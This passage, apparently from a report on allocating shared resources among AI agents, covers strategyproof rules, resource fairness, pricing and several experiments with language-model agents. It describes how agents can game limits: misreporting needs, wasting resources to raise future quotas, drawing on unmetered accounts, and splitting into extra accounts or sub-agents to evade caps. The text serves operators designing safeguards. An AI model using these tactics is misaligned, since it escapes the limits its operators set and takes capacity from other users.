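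Operators also seldom see all the bids at once. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Dehghan, Stein and colleagues, 2026) studies jobs that arrive one at a time and that a provider must accept or refuse immediately. Each job's value, duration and resource needs are private. The paper's mechanism requires that a higher value never reduce a job's chance of acceptance, and that a longer duration or larger resource requirement never increase it. The price of an accepted job is the lowest value at which the provider would still have accepted it. In the example with one slot, this price is again 6.

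Understating a job's length doesn't help its owner either, because the job then fails to finish and the owner still has to pay. This is true only if the provider stops jobs at their declared length, so this safeguard depends on a cut-off, as the sharing rules do.

Dehghan and colleagues trained a neural network to decide which jobs to accept, and built it so that training could not make it violate the two conditions. On a simulated stream of jobs, it achieved 97.8 per cent of an upper bound on the value that a planner who knew the future could reach. A simpler linear rule achieved 93.8 per cent, and accepting jobs in order of arrival achieved 89 per cent. The researchers designed the stream around choices that a linear rule can't represent, and they report that linear rules remain competitive on simpler streams. Still, the result shows that an operator can let a system learn whom to serve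 while keeping it strategyproof.

### Several resources at once

A job on a shared cluster needs processors, memory and bandwidth at once. Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness for this case in 2011. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) repeats their main example, in which a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of one user's jobs needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of another's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. A user's dominant resource is the one its jobs use the largest share of, relative to the cluster's total. For the first user that is memory, at 4/18 per job, and for the second it is processors, at 3/9.

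The rule equalises these dominant shares and makes them as large as possible. The first user runs three jobs and holds 12 of the 18 GB, and the second runs two and holds 6 of the 9 processors. Each has two thirds of its dominant resource, and all the processors are in use. When there is only one resource and agents always want more of it, the rule splits it equally.

Ghodsi and colleagues claimed that the rule is strategyproof, which is true if users can run fractions of a job. Suppose the first user claims to need 8 GB per job. Each job then raises its dominant share by twice as much, so the operator stops allocating to it sooner. It receives plenty of memory but only 1.8 processors, enough for 1.8 jobs instead of three. Tripling the whole request changes nothing, because a user who can run fractions of a job receives the same amount of each resource whatever the size of the declared job.

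Real jobs usually can't be divided, and Metin shows that the claim then fails. For example, two users have identical jobs, and the pool has room for four. If both are honest, each runs two. But if one user says each of its jobs is three times its true size, the operator can fill the pool by granting each user one job. The honest user then runs one job, while the other runs three in the space it was granted.

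Metin accepts that the original proof is mathematically consistent but objects that it describes a different system from the one people use. The more a user overstates a job's size, the more of the pool that user can take. In a pool with room for 400 jobs, a user who declares one job of 300 times the true size can take 300 places and leave 100 for everyone else. A user can get ahead by at most about one declared job, so a maximum job size limits the damage, but it also shuts out anyone whose job really is larger than the maximum.

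Metin's own algorithm calculates the ideal fractional shares and rounds them down to whole jobs. In the small example, the liar's half of the pool has room for two jobs of the true size but not for one job of the declared size, three, so the liar gets nothing. An honest user whose job really is that large also gets nothing, and half the pool stands idle.

Strategyproofness can also reduce efficiency when jobs are divisible, as Lou and Luo (2026) show in *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*. In one of their examples, two agents share two resources, which we can call processors and memory. To run at full scale, the first agent would need all the processors and half the memory, and the second would need 60 per cent of the processors and all the memory. The fair division with the highest total output lets the first agent run at 57 per cent of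 full scale and the second at 71 per cent.

That division gives the first agent a reason to lie. If it claims to need 60 per cent of the memory instead of half, the calculation gives each agent 62.5 per cent, so the first agent gains 5 percentage points and the second loses 9. Dominant resource fairness gives both agents 62.5 per cent whether or not the first agent lies. This lowers total output by about 3 per cent but removes the first agent's reason to misreport.

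The size of this sacrifice depends on the number of resources. Lou and Luo measure it against the best fair division, meaning the most productive one in which every agent does at least as well as with an equal split and no agent prefers another's bundle. With two resources and n agents, they construct a strategyproof rule for which the best fair division is never more than 1/n better, so with 50 agents the difference is at most 2 per cent. With three or more resources, any strategyproof rule that guarantees each agent the benefit of an equal split can fall short by a factor equal to the number of resources, even if it chooses the division partly at random.

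An operator might divide four resources among agents: tokens, web searches, memory and computing time. In the worst case, insisting on both guarantees could then leave it with about a quarter of the output of the best fair division. Lou and Luo's rule stayed close to the best fair division in simulations, some of them based on data from Google's clusters, but these covered only two resources. The typical loss with four resources is therefore unclear.

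### When today's report affects tomorrow's share

The uniform rule needs all requests at once, so it can't be used when each agent must receive its share before the next one reports. Salamat and colleagues analyse a planner who visits agents one after another, each of which alone knows its need, and can't take anything back. If the planner announces a cap before each report and grants the smaller of the request and the cap, each agent does best by reporting its need truthfully, for the same reason as under the uniform rule. When there are only two agents and a surplus does little harm, no other rule that makes truthful reporting the best choice performs better than a well-chosen cap.

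When a surplus harms an agent, the planner can sometimes do better by offering only certain amounts. In one example, the first agent may have any amount up to 0.071 of a unit, or exactly 0.176. An agent that needs 0.12 takes the smaller amount, because the larger one would leave it with too much surplus. This leaves more for the second agent and raises the planner's fairness score from 0.35 to 0.37. The score roughly tracks the share of need met for the worst-served agent.

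The researchers also simulated what happens when a planner wrongly assumes honesty. They calculated the best rule for truthful agents and then let three strategic agents exploit it, in 1,440 scenarios with supplies of between 20 and 200 per cent of expected need. The rule did the most damage in moderate shortages. Strategic reporting lowered the fairness score by an average of 36.4 percentage points when supplies were at 40 per cent of expected need, and by 34.0 points at 60 per cent. False reports can shift the most resources at these levels. When almost nothing is available, the planner gives little even to an agent that claims a great need, and when there is plenty, agents get what they need without lying.

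These agents knew the rule and found the exact best lie, so the figures show how much an operator could lose to perfect strategists. Rules that made honest reporting the best strategy recovered part of the loss. The pattern is more useful than the percentages because it suggests that an operator should check reports most carefully during a moderate shortage, when checking may feel least urgent.

Each agent in that model reports only once. When the same agents return every day, fairness over time also matters. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example with three agents that each contribute one unit per round to a common pool.

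| | Need in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Total received without memory | Total received with credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent 3 | 0, 0, 6 | 1 | 3 |

The column without memory shows the uniform rule applied separately in each round. This is strategyproof, but the third agent lends its unit twice and gets nothing back. Zahedi and Freeman propose a rule, LendRecoup, that records such loans as credit. The third agent can then reclaim what it lent in the third round, and all three agents end up with the same total.

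Credit gives agents a new reason to lie about their needs. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no anonymous rule can be strategyproof, repay credit in their sense and waste nothing. Their proof uses an agent that needs one unit in the first of five rounds but reports that it needs none. It gives up that unit and gains credit, so it receives 1.5 units instead of 1 in the second round and 3 instead of 2 in the fifth, which raises its total from 4 to 4.5. An operator therefore has to drop one of the three properties, by ignoring the past, never letting agents borrow from one another, or accepting that agents will sometimes gain by lying.

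Under LendRecoup, an agent can gain from some lies, but not in the round in which it tells them. It has to sacrifice something now for a later gain, which requires a fairly good forecast of its own needs and everyone else's. This partly protects against shortsighted agents, but less so against agents that plan well or see the same pattern of demand every day. In simulations with 50 agents and demand taken from Google's records, no agent did worse under LendRecoup than if it had kept its own contribution. Under two earlier rules that also take past allocations into account, about 36 per cent of agents did worse.

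Prices have the same weakness when the operator keeps adjusting them to demand. Suppose the price has settled at 2.31 and the operator changes it each round by 0.05 times the excess demand. Agent D halves its use for one round and loses about 44 credits of benefit. The price drops to 1.15 and climbs back over several rounds, and by then agent D has gained about 86 credits from cheaper units. This also risks exceeding the limit, because at a price of 1.15 the four agents demand 115 units in the next round.

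Dai and colleagues found that simulated agents can learn by trial and error to misreport what a resource is worth to them. This happened in games of 1,000 rounds in which the operator used a standard method for adjusting its internal prices. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments remove what an agent could gain in the current round by lying, but they don't stop it from lying now to influence later prices.

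One remedy is to freeze the internal prices for several rounds at a time, so that a false report takes effect late or not at all. The operator also makes some allocations at random, in a way that immediately leaves a lying agent worse off. An agent that cares less about later rounds than about the current one then does best to report almost truthfully. Freezing prices slows the operator's learning, and in a simple version the total value lost over T rounds grows roughly as T<sup>2/3</sup>. In a more elaborate version, the operator predicts demand in advance, which reduces this to about √T, close to the best possible even with honest agents.

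In both versions total consumption stays within the budget with certainty, though that budget covers all the rounds together and not each one separately.

### Honest mistakes

All these results assume that an agent knows its own need. If it doesn't, a strategyproof rule only ensures that the agent does best to report its estimate, however wrong. In the experiment where GPT-4.1 Mini agents requested enough for the whole group, some had misunderstood what they were supposed to ask for, so removing the reward for lying wouldn't have corrected their requests.

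The uniform rule is more robust than proportional sharing to errors by agents whose needs are above the ceiling, but it can be less robust to errors by agents whose needs are below it. Under the uniform rule, agent D gets 35 units whether it estimates its need at 45 or 90, while under proportional sharing its error would change every agent's share. If agent B needs 20 units but estimates 35, the uniform rule gives it 30, so 10 sit idle and agents C and D lose 5 each. Proportional sharing would waste only about 4 units on B's error.

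An honest agent that is unsure how much it will need may sensibly request more than it expects to use. Suppose a task is equally likely to need 10 or 20 units and fails if it runs out. Its agent should request 20, even though it will use only 15 on average. If every agent does this, total requests can far exceed capacity even when actual use would have fitted easily. The operator can't tell from the requests alone whether the agents are being cautious or greedy.

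An operator can reduce the waste by taking back units an agent turns out not to need, as in the contracts where sub-agents return their unused budget. It can also ask for a range instead of a single number, or let agents revise their requests after starting work. Revisions help the agent whose programming task grows halfway through, but they also give a strategic agent a second chance to respond to the other agents' requests.

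Penalties for inaccurate reports are harder to get right. In the mechanism of Dehghan and colleagues, an owner who underestimates how long a job will take loses the job and still pays, just as an owner who lied would. An agent that faces such a penalty will add a larger margin to its next request. A penalty for requesting too much encourages smaller requests, which may leave honest agents short when a task is harder than expected. Comparing each agent's requests with its metered use over many days would at least reveal which agents habitually ask for too much, unless they learn to waste the surplus so that their use matches their requests.

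## The assumption that demand can be observed

Comparing an agent's requests with its metered use is informative only if the meter reading reflects what the agent needed. "Observable demand" can mean an agent's need, its request, its consumption, or the state of the resource, which is its current capacity and how much of that is in use. An operator can see one of these perfectly and know little about the others. A meter on the main supply may show 100 units in use without showing which agents are using them. If agent C's own meter reads 35, the agent may have needed exactly 35, needed 40 but been capped at 35, or needed 10 and wasted the rest.

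None of the safeguards requires the operator to see directly how much each agent needs, although how well resources are allocated depends on it. The table shows what the operator must see to keep total use within capacity.

| Safeguard | What the operator must see | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on each agent's use | Each agent's consumption | Before the agent's next call |
| Limit on total use | Total consumption, including calls in progress | Before admitting another call |
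| Sharing rule or auction, with a cut-off | All requests or bids, then each agent's consumption | Requests before granting any, consumption before the next call |
| Tradable permits, with a cut-off | Each agent's consumption and permits | Before the agent's next call |
| Price adjusted every round | Total consumption at the current price | Before an excess does damage |
| Fixed price | How demand responds to price | Before setting the price |

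All of these safeguards also assume that the operator knows the current capacity. Ceilings that add up to 100 units protect a service that can supply 100. If a quarter of its machines fail, the same ceilings let agents demand a third more than the service can supply.

A reading can be accurate when taken but out of date when a program acts on it. Suppose two programs admit agents to the same resource, and both read that 80 units are in use. If each then admits an agent that needs 20, total use reaches 120, although each program expected 100. To avoid this, the programs need a shared count that the first one updates before the second one reads it.

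### Learning demand without exceeding the limit

An operator that relies on a price has to know how demand responds to it, and usually finds out by trying different prices. If the first price is too low, the operator learns this only after agents have exceeded the limit. Starting high avoids this only if the step size is small enough, and how small it must be depends on the demand curve the operator is still trying to learn. For the four agents, a step size of 0.2 takes the price from 5 to zero in one round, and use jumps from 65 units to 130.

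Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Safe Pricing Mechanisms for Distributed Resource Allocation with Bandit Feedback*, developed a method for learning demand while staying within capacity. The operator posts prices each day and measures what each user consumes, but never asks users about their needs. It models user i's average consumption at price p<sub>i</sub> as

x<sub>i</sub>(p<sub>i</sub>) = h<sub>i</sub>(p<sub>i</sub>) · θ<sub>i</sub>

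Here h<sub>i</sub> lists known ways demand can respond to price, such as the typical responses of an electric car and a washing machine. The unknown θ<sub>i</sub> describes how much each one contributes to user i's demand.

The operator begins with a set of prices that would be safe even if demand were as high as it could be. It tries prices from this set at random for a while and works out which values of θ fit the measurements. From then on, it posts only prices that would keep average use within capacity for every value of θ that still fits. Among these, it picks the price that would benefit users most under the most favourable of those values. As more measurements rule out more values of θ, lower prices can become safe.

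Suppose the operator knows that the four agents' total demand has the form θ(1 − p/10), but doesn't know θ, their total need. The true value is 130.

| What the operator knows about total need | Lowest safe price | Actual average use at that price |
|---|---|---|
| At most 200 | 5.00 | 65.0 |
| Between 120 and 140 | 2.86 | 92.9 |
| Between 128 and 132 | 2.42 | 98.5 |

Use approaches 100 from below, so the operator's uncertainty leaves some capacity idle instead of causing a breach. The total value lost over T days grows roughly as T<sup>2/3</sup>, so the average loss per day halves when the period is eight times as long. Hutchinson and colleagues also simulated 37 electricity customers on a network modelled on a real one. They ran two versions of the method for five simulated years each, and neither violated any constraint, although the operator had only two price levels to choose from.

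The method depends on knowing some safe prices at the start. Hutchinson and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, since an operator that knows nothing can't be sure its first price is safe. A power company can estimate the most its customers' appliances could draw, but a service whose customers can start another thousand agents overnight may have no comparable upper bound.

The list of possible responses must also be right. Suppose agent D demands 60 units when the price is below 3 and none otherwise. At a price of 5, the operator measures only 35 units. If it assumes that all demand follows the curve in the example, it concludes that total need is 70 units and that it can safely make the resource free. Use then jumps to 130 units. This all-or-nothing response is quite plausible for an agent whose instructions include a maximum price.

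Even if the model is right, the guarantee covers only average consumption and holds only with high probability. Suppose capacity is 100 units a day and daily use is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of 3 units. If the average is 100, use exceeds capacity on half of all days. To reduce that to about one day in a thousand, the operator would have to aim for an average just below 91. The method also assumes that users don't change their behaviour to influence later prices, so it offers no protection against an agent that briefly cuts its use to make the price fall.

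### Accurate information that draws a crowd

Agents may also need to observe the resource, so that they can avoid a crowded server or return to one that has recovered. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* tested what happens when all agents receive the same information. Each of 16 agents had four rounds to complete one job. In every round, server A could process six jobs and server B could process two. If too many agents chose the same server, a lottery decided which jobs to reject. The agents saw a report of each server's capacity that was always two rounds old.

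In a first trial, both servers worked throughout, and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, completed and rejected in the previous round. All 12 groups followed the same pattern.

| Round | Jobs remaining | What the agents chose | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | All chose A | 6 |
| Second | 10 | All chose B | 2 |
| Third | 8 | All chose A | 6 |
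| Fourth | 2 | Last two jobs | 2 |

The servers could have finished all 16 jobs in two rounds, but the groups took four. The counts were correct, and each agent had a good reason to leave the crowded server for the idle one, but all the others had the same reason. When the researchers hid the counts, most rejected agents tried server A again, and the groups finished sooner.

The counts helped in another trial, where server A was down for the first two rounds. The capacity report was two rounds old, so it still listed A as unavailable in the third and fourth rounds, after A had recovered. If an agent tried A in the third round and succeeded, the counts showed this to the others in time for the last round. With one version of the report, agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 74 per cent of deadlines without the counts and 20 per cent with them. With a different version, adding a 69-word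 explanation of how A might recover cut Luna's missed deadlines from 61 to 7 per cent.

Knowing that A had recovered did not help agents divide the remaining work. In a final round, nine jobs were left and every agent had a true record of a recent success at A. In all 24 groups of Haiku agents that also had the explanation, all nine agents chose A. Server A completed six jobs and B completed none, although together they could have completed eight. Each agent also chose poorly for itself, because with the other eight at A, it had a two in three chance of success there but would have been certain to succeed at B. Telling Haiku agents that nine of them were competing made no difference.

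Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol still did much better with the shared record, completing an average of 6 jobs with it and 2.1 without it. But when the researchers reduced A's capacity to three, sharing the record lowered Luna's average from 4.7 jobs to 3.8, out of a possible five, because more agents crowded into A.

The agents couldn't see each other's choices, so they weren't copying one another. They received identical prompts, which gave each of them the same probability of choosing A. Nine agents choosing independently with the same probability do best when each chooses A about 74 per cent of the time, which completes 7.4 jobs on average. None of the five models tested reached that level after seeing the record. Four sent nearly every request to A, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs.

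Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions on how to use it, helped two of the models. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The same set of numbers appeared in the last two columns, and the overall share of requests sent to A hardly changed. The improvement came from agents in the same group making different choices. Haiku kept choosing A whatever number it saw, and Luna barely changed. In a related test, Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

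An explicit rule was more reliable for some models. When agents with numbers below 0.22 had to choose B and the rest had to choose A, Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed an average of 7.46 of the eight jobs. Some groups still had too many or too few agents at B by chance. Completing all eight jobs every time would require a coordinator to assign the places.

Accurate shared information can therefore cause crowding by itself. The servers in this experiment rejected excess jobs, so use stayed within the limit but some capacity sat idle. The same response could overload a radio channel where nothing blocks excess traffic. An operator that announces free capacity should also decide who gets it, or at least send different agents to different places. This matters less when there is room for everyone. When only six jobs were left, or there was one more round to finish them, Haiku's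 unanimous choice of A caused no loss.

### Wasting now to get more later

Operators often treat an agent's past use as evidence of need, because use seems harder to fake than a request. But if past use determines future limits, an agent can gain by using more than it needs.

Suppose the four agents start with ceilings of 10, 20, 35 and 35 units, and the operator sets each day's ceilings in proportion to the previous day's use. On a quiet day, agent D needs only 10 units. If it uses only those and the others use their full ceilings, total use is 75 and D's ceiling for the next day falls to 13.3, even if it then needs 60 again. If D uses another 25 units on pointless calculations, its ceiling stays at 35. Wasting 25 units today gains it 21.7 useful units tomorrow, which is worth doing if the units are free. The rule also discourages efficiency, because an agent that learns to do the same work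 with half the resources gets a lower ceiling afterwards.

Data-centre users have inflated their measured use to get machines. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, the slides for a 2011 talk by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues on their sharing rule, describes a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could guarantee a certain level of use, such as 80 per cent. Users raised their figures with busy-loops, which keep a processor occupied without doing useful work. The slides don't give the company's name or the number of users who did this.

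Language-model agents could waste resources in less obvious ways, because a long chain of reasoning or a fourth check of the same answer can look like real work. Some existing limits would also give them a reason to do so. If a provider restricts how far a customer can exceed its recent peak, as Anthropic does, a customer that expects a busy hour can gain by sending unnecessary requests beforehand to raise that peak.

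Operators that pay users to cut their demand face a similar problem, because they must estimate what each user would otherwise have consumed. A paper mill in Lincoln, Maine, exploited such an estimate in 2007. New England's grid operator paid large customers for reductions during peak hours, measured against a baseline of normal use. For a new participant, the initial baseline was the average power drawn from the grid between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on its first five business days.

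The mill usually generated some of its own electricity. According to *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), issued by FERC, the US federal energy regulator, the mill turned its generator down by 3 megawatts shortly before measurement began each morning and turned it back up just after measurement ended. It bought the missing power from the grid for about $10,000 in total. FERC's earlier *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) found that the metered load had risen from about 16 megawatts to 19 during those hours. When the mill returned to its normal routine, it appeared to be saving 3 megawatts.

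The baseline should have fallen once the mill's normal use was on record, but the programme left out of the calculation any day when it had accepted an offer to cut demand. It did this so that real cuts would not lower the baseline and reduce later payments. The mill submitted offers at the minimum price almost every working day, and the operator nearly always accepted them. After six months, the baseline had fallen only from 19.4 to 17.7 megawatts, and the mill had received $379,016, about 38 times what it spent on extra power.

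FERC concluded that this was fraud. In the settlement, the mill's owner admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that they amounted to fraud. In a similar case, FERC's enforcement staff concluded that consumers paid $3.3 million for reductions that another company, Rumford Paper, never made (FERC, 2013).

Inflated baselines can also push total use over the limit if the operator counts on the promised cuts. Suppose it correctly expects the four agents to need 130 units and pays them to give up 30. If half the promised cuts exist only on paper because the baselines were inflated, total use is 115 units, not the 100 it planned for. Charging for every unit makes waste more expensive, but that didn't deter the mill, which paid for its extra power and later received payments worth far more. New England's grid operator responded in February 2008 by raising the minimum offer from $50 to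 $121 per megawatt-hour, so that it would accept offers less often and baselines would update more regularly.

### Use that no meter records

The mill's meter accurately measured power from the grid but not from the mill's own generator, so a switch from one source to the other looked like a change in demand. Unmetered use can do more damage than a false baseline, because it can push total use over the limit even when every agent stays within its metered limit.

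If agent i uses m<sub>i</sub> units that the meter records and z<sub>i</sub> that it doesn't, cutting agents off at their grants ensures only that Σm<sub>i</sub> ≤ C, while actual use is Σm<sub>i</sub> + Σz<sub>i</sub>. Suppose the uniform rule has divided all 100 units, giving agents C and D 35 each, and agent D obtains another 20. The effect depends on where D gets them.

| Source of agent D's 20 extra units | Total on the agents' meters | Load on the shared server |
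|---|---|---|
| Agent C's account | 100 | 100 |
| An account on the same server that the operator doesn't count | 100 | 120 |
| Another provider | 100 | 100 |

If agent D uses agent C's account, the total stays within capacity, but agent C has only 15 units left. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a related case at a cloud provider that set separate quotas for the map and reduce stages of data-processing jobs. Some users found that the map quota was low, so they ran their map work in slots intended for reduce work. The provider could still count the occupied slots, but the map quota no longer limited how much map work users ran.

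An account that the agents' meters don't count can overload the server while those meters show use within the limit. Any safeguard that relies on the meters then fails, whether it uses ceilings, permits or prices. A price-setter also underestimates demand. If its meters miss a fifth of all use and it adjusts the price until they read 100 units, actual use is 125.

Resources from another provider don't add to the load on this server, and may reduce it. But they matter if the limit is meant to control an agent's total computing, its electricity use or its principal's spending. In that case, Agent D is using 55 units when the limit is 35. To enforce such a limit, the operator needs records from every provider the agent can reach, or must block access to any provider whose records it can't see.

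The operator of a single server or power line can measure total use at the point of supply. A reading of 120 there, when the agents' meters total 100, shows that 20 units went unrecorded, but not who used them. If the operator can't find out and cuts every agent by the same proportion, agents A, B and C lose a sixth of their supply because of agent D's unrecorded use.

The operator can also leave room for unmetered use by granting only 80 of the 100 units. This works only if unmetered use never exceeds 20, and a smaller allowance gives agents more reason to look for unmetered units. Raising the price of metered units has the same effect if unmetered units cost less. A reserve based on past unmetered use may therefore be too small once the tighter limit is in place.

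## The assumption that each agent is small and acts alone

An agent can gain from its size even if it makes no false report and the meters record every unit. Market-clearing prices work as described so far only if agents are price-takers, meaning that they don't try to move the price. This is a fair assumption for one agent among thousands, but agent D, with 46 per cent of the need, can gain by buying less than it wants at the current price.

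If D buys only 31.6 units while A, B and C remain price-takers, the price has to fall to 0.23 before those three will use the rest.

| | D as a price-taker | D holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | 2.31 | 0.23 |
| Agent D's use | 46.2 | 31.6 |
| Other agents' use | 53.8 | 68.4 |
| D's gain after paying, in credits | 178 | 226 |
| Total value of all use, in credits | 615 | 583 |

D gives up 14.6 units but cuts its bill from 107 credits to 7. Total use stays at 100 units, but the other agents value the extra units less than D would have, so total value falls by 5 per cent. Agent A, with 8 per cent of the need, would gain less than 0.2 credits by doing the same.

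### The Kelly mechanism and its worst case

How much harm large agents can do in this way depends on the market's rules. The best-known result concerns a scheme that the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed in 1997 for sharing network capacity. Each agent i bids an amount of money, w<sub>i</sub>, and pays it. The operator then divides the whole capacity in proportion to the bids:

x<sub>i</sub> = C · w<sub>i</sub> / Σw

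The price per unit is therefore Σw/C. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015) notes that the scheme is widely used in network pricing and that several distributed computing systems have used it to allocate resources.

Kelly proved that the division has the highest possible total value if all agents are price-takers. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, asked what happens when agents know that their bids move the price. A price-taker raises its bid until its last unit is worth exactly the price. An agent that anticipates its effect on the price stops earlier, at the point where

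(value of its last unit) · (1 − x<sub>i</sub>/C) = price

The factor in brackets appears because a higher bid also raises the price of the units the agent already had. This has little effect on an agent with a thousandth of the capacity, but an agent with half the capacity stops raising its bid when its last unit is still worth twice the price.

To find the worst case, set capacity at 1. One large agent values the resource at 1 per unit, and a crowd of tiny agents value it at s per unit, where s is between 0 and 1. The best division gives everything to the large agent, for a total value of 1. But the tiny agents keep bidding until the price reaches s, and the large agent stops when 1 − x = s. It therefore gets a share of 1 − s, and the crowd gets the remaining s. The total value is

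(1 − s) · 1 + s · s = 1 − s + s²

which is smallest when s is one half.

| Value per unit to the tiny agents, s | Large agent's share | Total value, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 91% |

When s is small, the price is low and the large agent takes most of the resource. When s is close to 1, most of the resource goes to agents that value it only slightly less than the large agent does. When s is one half, the large agent bids 0.25 and gets half the capacity. Doubling its bid would raise its share only to two thirds and reduce its gain after payment from 0.25 to 0.17.

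Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that no other case is worse, as long as each extra unit is worth no more to an agent than the one before. They show that the loss is largest with straight-line values like those above, and that it grows as the rest of the capacity is split among more and smaller agents. With only two agents, the maximum loss is about 17 per cent. The 25 per cent bound also holds for networks of several resources, with a small change to the rules. If the supplier can add capacity at a rising cost, the maximum loss is 34 per cent, according to *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*.

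The bound concerns only allocation quality. The shares always add up to C, whatever agents bid, so strategic bidding can't push total use over the limit if the operator cuts each agent off at its share. The bound doesn't cover tasks that fail unless their agent gets everything it needs, because the last unit of the resource is worth far more to such a task than the first.

The loss can also be much smaller than 25 per cent. If agents A to D all bid strategically in the Kelly mechanism, D's share falls only from 46.2 units to 43.9, and total value drops by about 0.2 per cent. The shares change little because all four agents lower their bids, and lowering every bid by the same proportion would leave the shares unchanged. The price falls more, from 2.31 to 1.50, so an operator that used it to judge the value of extra capacity would underestimate that value by about a third.

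In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Google's Gemini Pro play this game in separate sessions, bidding simultaneously. When the prompt told agents to maximise their gain in the current round only, their bids settled over repeated rounds at the strategic equilibrium that Johari and Tsitsiklis analysed. The prompt contained the formula for the agent's gain, so the result shows that these agents could use it to work out how their bids affected their payoffs, but not that they would work this out without it. Agents told to maximise their gain over many rounds changed their bids slowly, and the bids they ended up with depended on their first moves, which were partly random.

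### One agent posing as several

An agent can get around a cap by opening a second account or by starting a sub-agent with a fresh budget. If the cap is 35 units per account and nothing limits the total, agent D can use 30 units through each of two accounts, which raises total use from 100 to 125.

The table shows what happens to agent D under different rules when it splits its request of 60 units into two requests of 30.

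| | D's units with one account | D's units with two accounts | Total use with two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 35 per account, no total limit | 35 | 60 | 125 |
| Uniform rule | 35 | 46.7 | 100 |
| Proportional sharing | 46.2 | 46.2 | 100 |
| Equal cut | 52.5 | 48 | 100 |

Under the uniform rule, the total stays at 100, but the common ceiling falls from 35 to 23.3 because the operator now sees three large requests. Agent D receives 23.3 units twice, and agent C loses 11.7 units. If D instead used four accounts requesting 15 units each, it would get all 60 units and leave B and C with 15 each. The rule is strategyproof only if each agent makes a single request.

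Proportional sharing has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. An agent gains nothing from extra accounts, because two requests of 30 receive the same total as one request of 60, but it can gain by inflating its request. Splitting doesn't help under the Kelly mechanism either, because two half-sized bids buy the same share as one full bid.

Charging for accounts could make splitting unprofitable, but a fee high enough to deter a large agent can be hard on a small one. Under the value curves used for pricing, D gains about 37 credits' worth of extra use a day from its second account, so a daily fee of 38 credits per account would outweigh that gain. Agent A values its entire 10 units at 50 credits, so the same fee would take most of what A gains from the service.

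Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, studied the problem in auctions where bidders may want several different items. They call an auction false-name-proof if each bidder does best by bidding honestly under a single name, whatever the others do. An auction with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments is not false-name-proof, although honest bidding is best for a bidder who has only one name.

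In their example, adapted to computing, an operator auctions two different server slots. One agent values each slot at 7 credits and the pair at 14. A rival needs both slots and values the pair at 12. If the first agent bids under one name, it wins both slots and pays 12, the loss it causes the rival. If it bids 7 for one slot under one name and 7 for the other slot under another, it still wins both, but the operator calculates each name's payment as if the other name belonged to a separate agent. If either bid were removed, the rival would gain 12 by winning both slots, and the other name would lose a slot worth 7. The operator therefore charges each name 12 − 7 = 5, and the agent pays 10 instead of 12.

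Better payments can't fully solve this. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction of this kind can be false-name-proof and also always choose the most valuable division. The same numbers show why:

- Suppose two separate agents each value a different slot at 7 and face the rival's bid of 12. Each would still win after claiming a value just above 5, so an honest auction can't charge either of them more than about 5.
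- One agent that values each slot at 7 could pose as those two, so the auction can't charge it more than about 10 for the pair.
- An agent that values each slot at only 5.50 should lose, because 11 is less than 12. But by claiming to value each slot at 7, it would win both for about 10 and gain 1 credit.

The auction must therefore either give up some efficiency or let bidders gain from using false names or reporting false values. However, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments are false-name-proof when the units are identical and each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the last. These conditions hold for the four agents and their interchangeable units of capacity, but not for agents that need particular combinations of services or get nothing from a partial amount.

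An operator might try to recognise false accounts by their behaviour. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested how well language-model buyers could do this in a simulated used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers. One dishonest principal controlled 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers, which advertised poor cars as good ones in different writing styles. When buyers' reviews ruined a false seller's reputation, the principal replaced that seller with a new one whose reputation started at 0.8 out of 1.

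Three false sellers earned less than 5 per cent of all revenue, and nine earned 10 to 17 per cent. Honest sellers also lost trade, because wary buyers made about 6 bids per round instead of 10. The false sellers' average reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 while honest sellers' stayed almost perfect, but buyers didn't use this difference consistently. With six false sellers, a prompt that told buyers to check listings against typical prices and reputations cut the false sellers' share of revenue by about 30 per cent. Training a small model to detect false sellers raised its detection rate from 88 to 92 per cent.

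These sellers were committing fraud, and a buyer could compare the car with the description after each purchase. An operator that receives two requests for 30 units has much less evidence, since both may come from agents with real work to do. The false identities were also part of the experiment's design, so it doesn't show that agents would create them unprompted. The replacement of ruined sellers is the most relevant part for shared resources, because if an operator reduces the limits of agents that misbehave, a principal can abandon the affected account and start again with a full allowance.

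### Agents that act together

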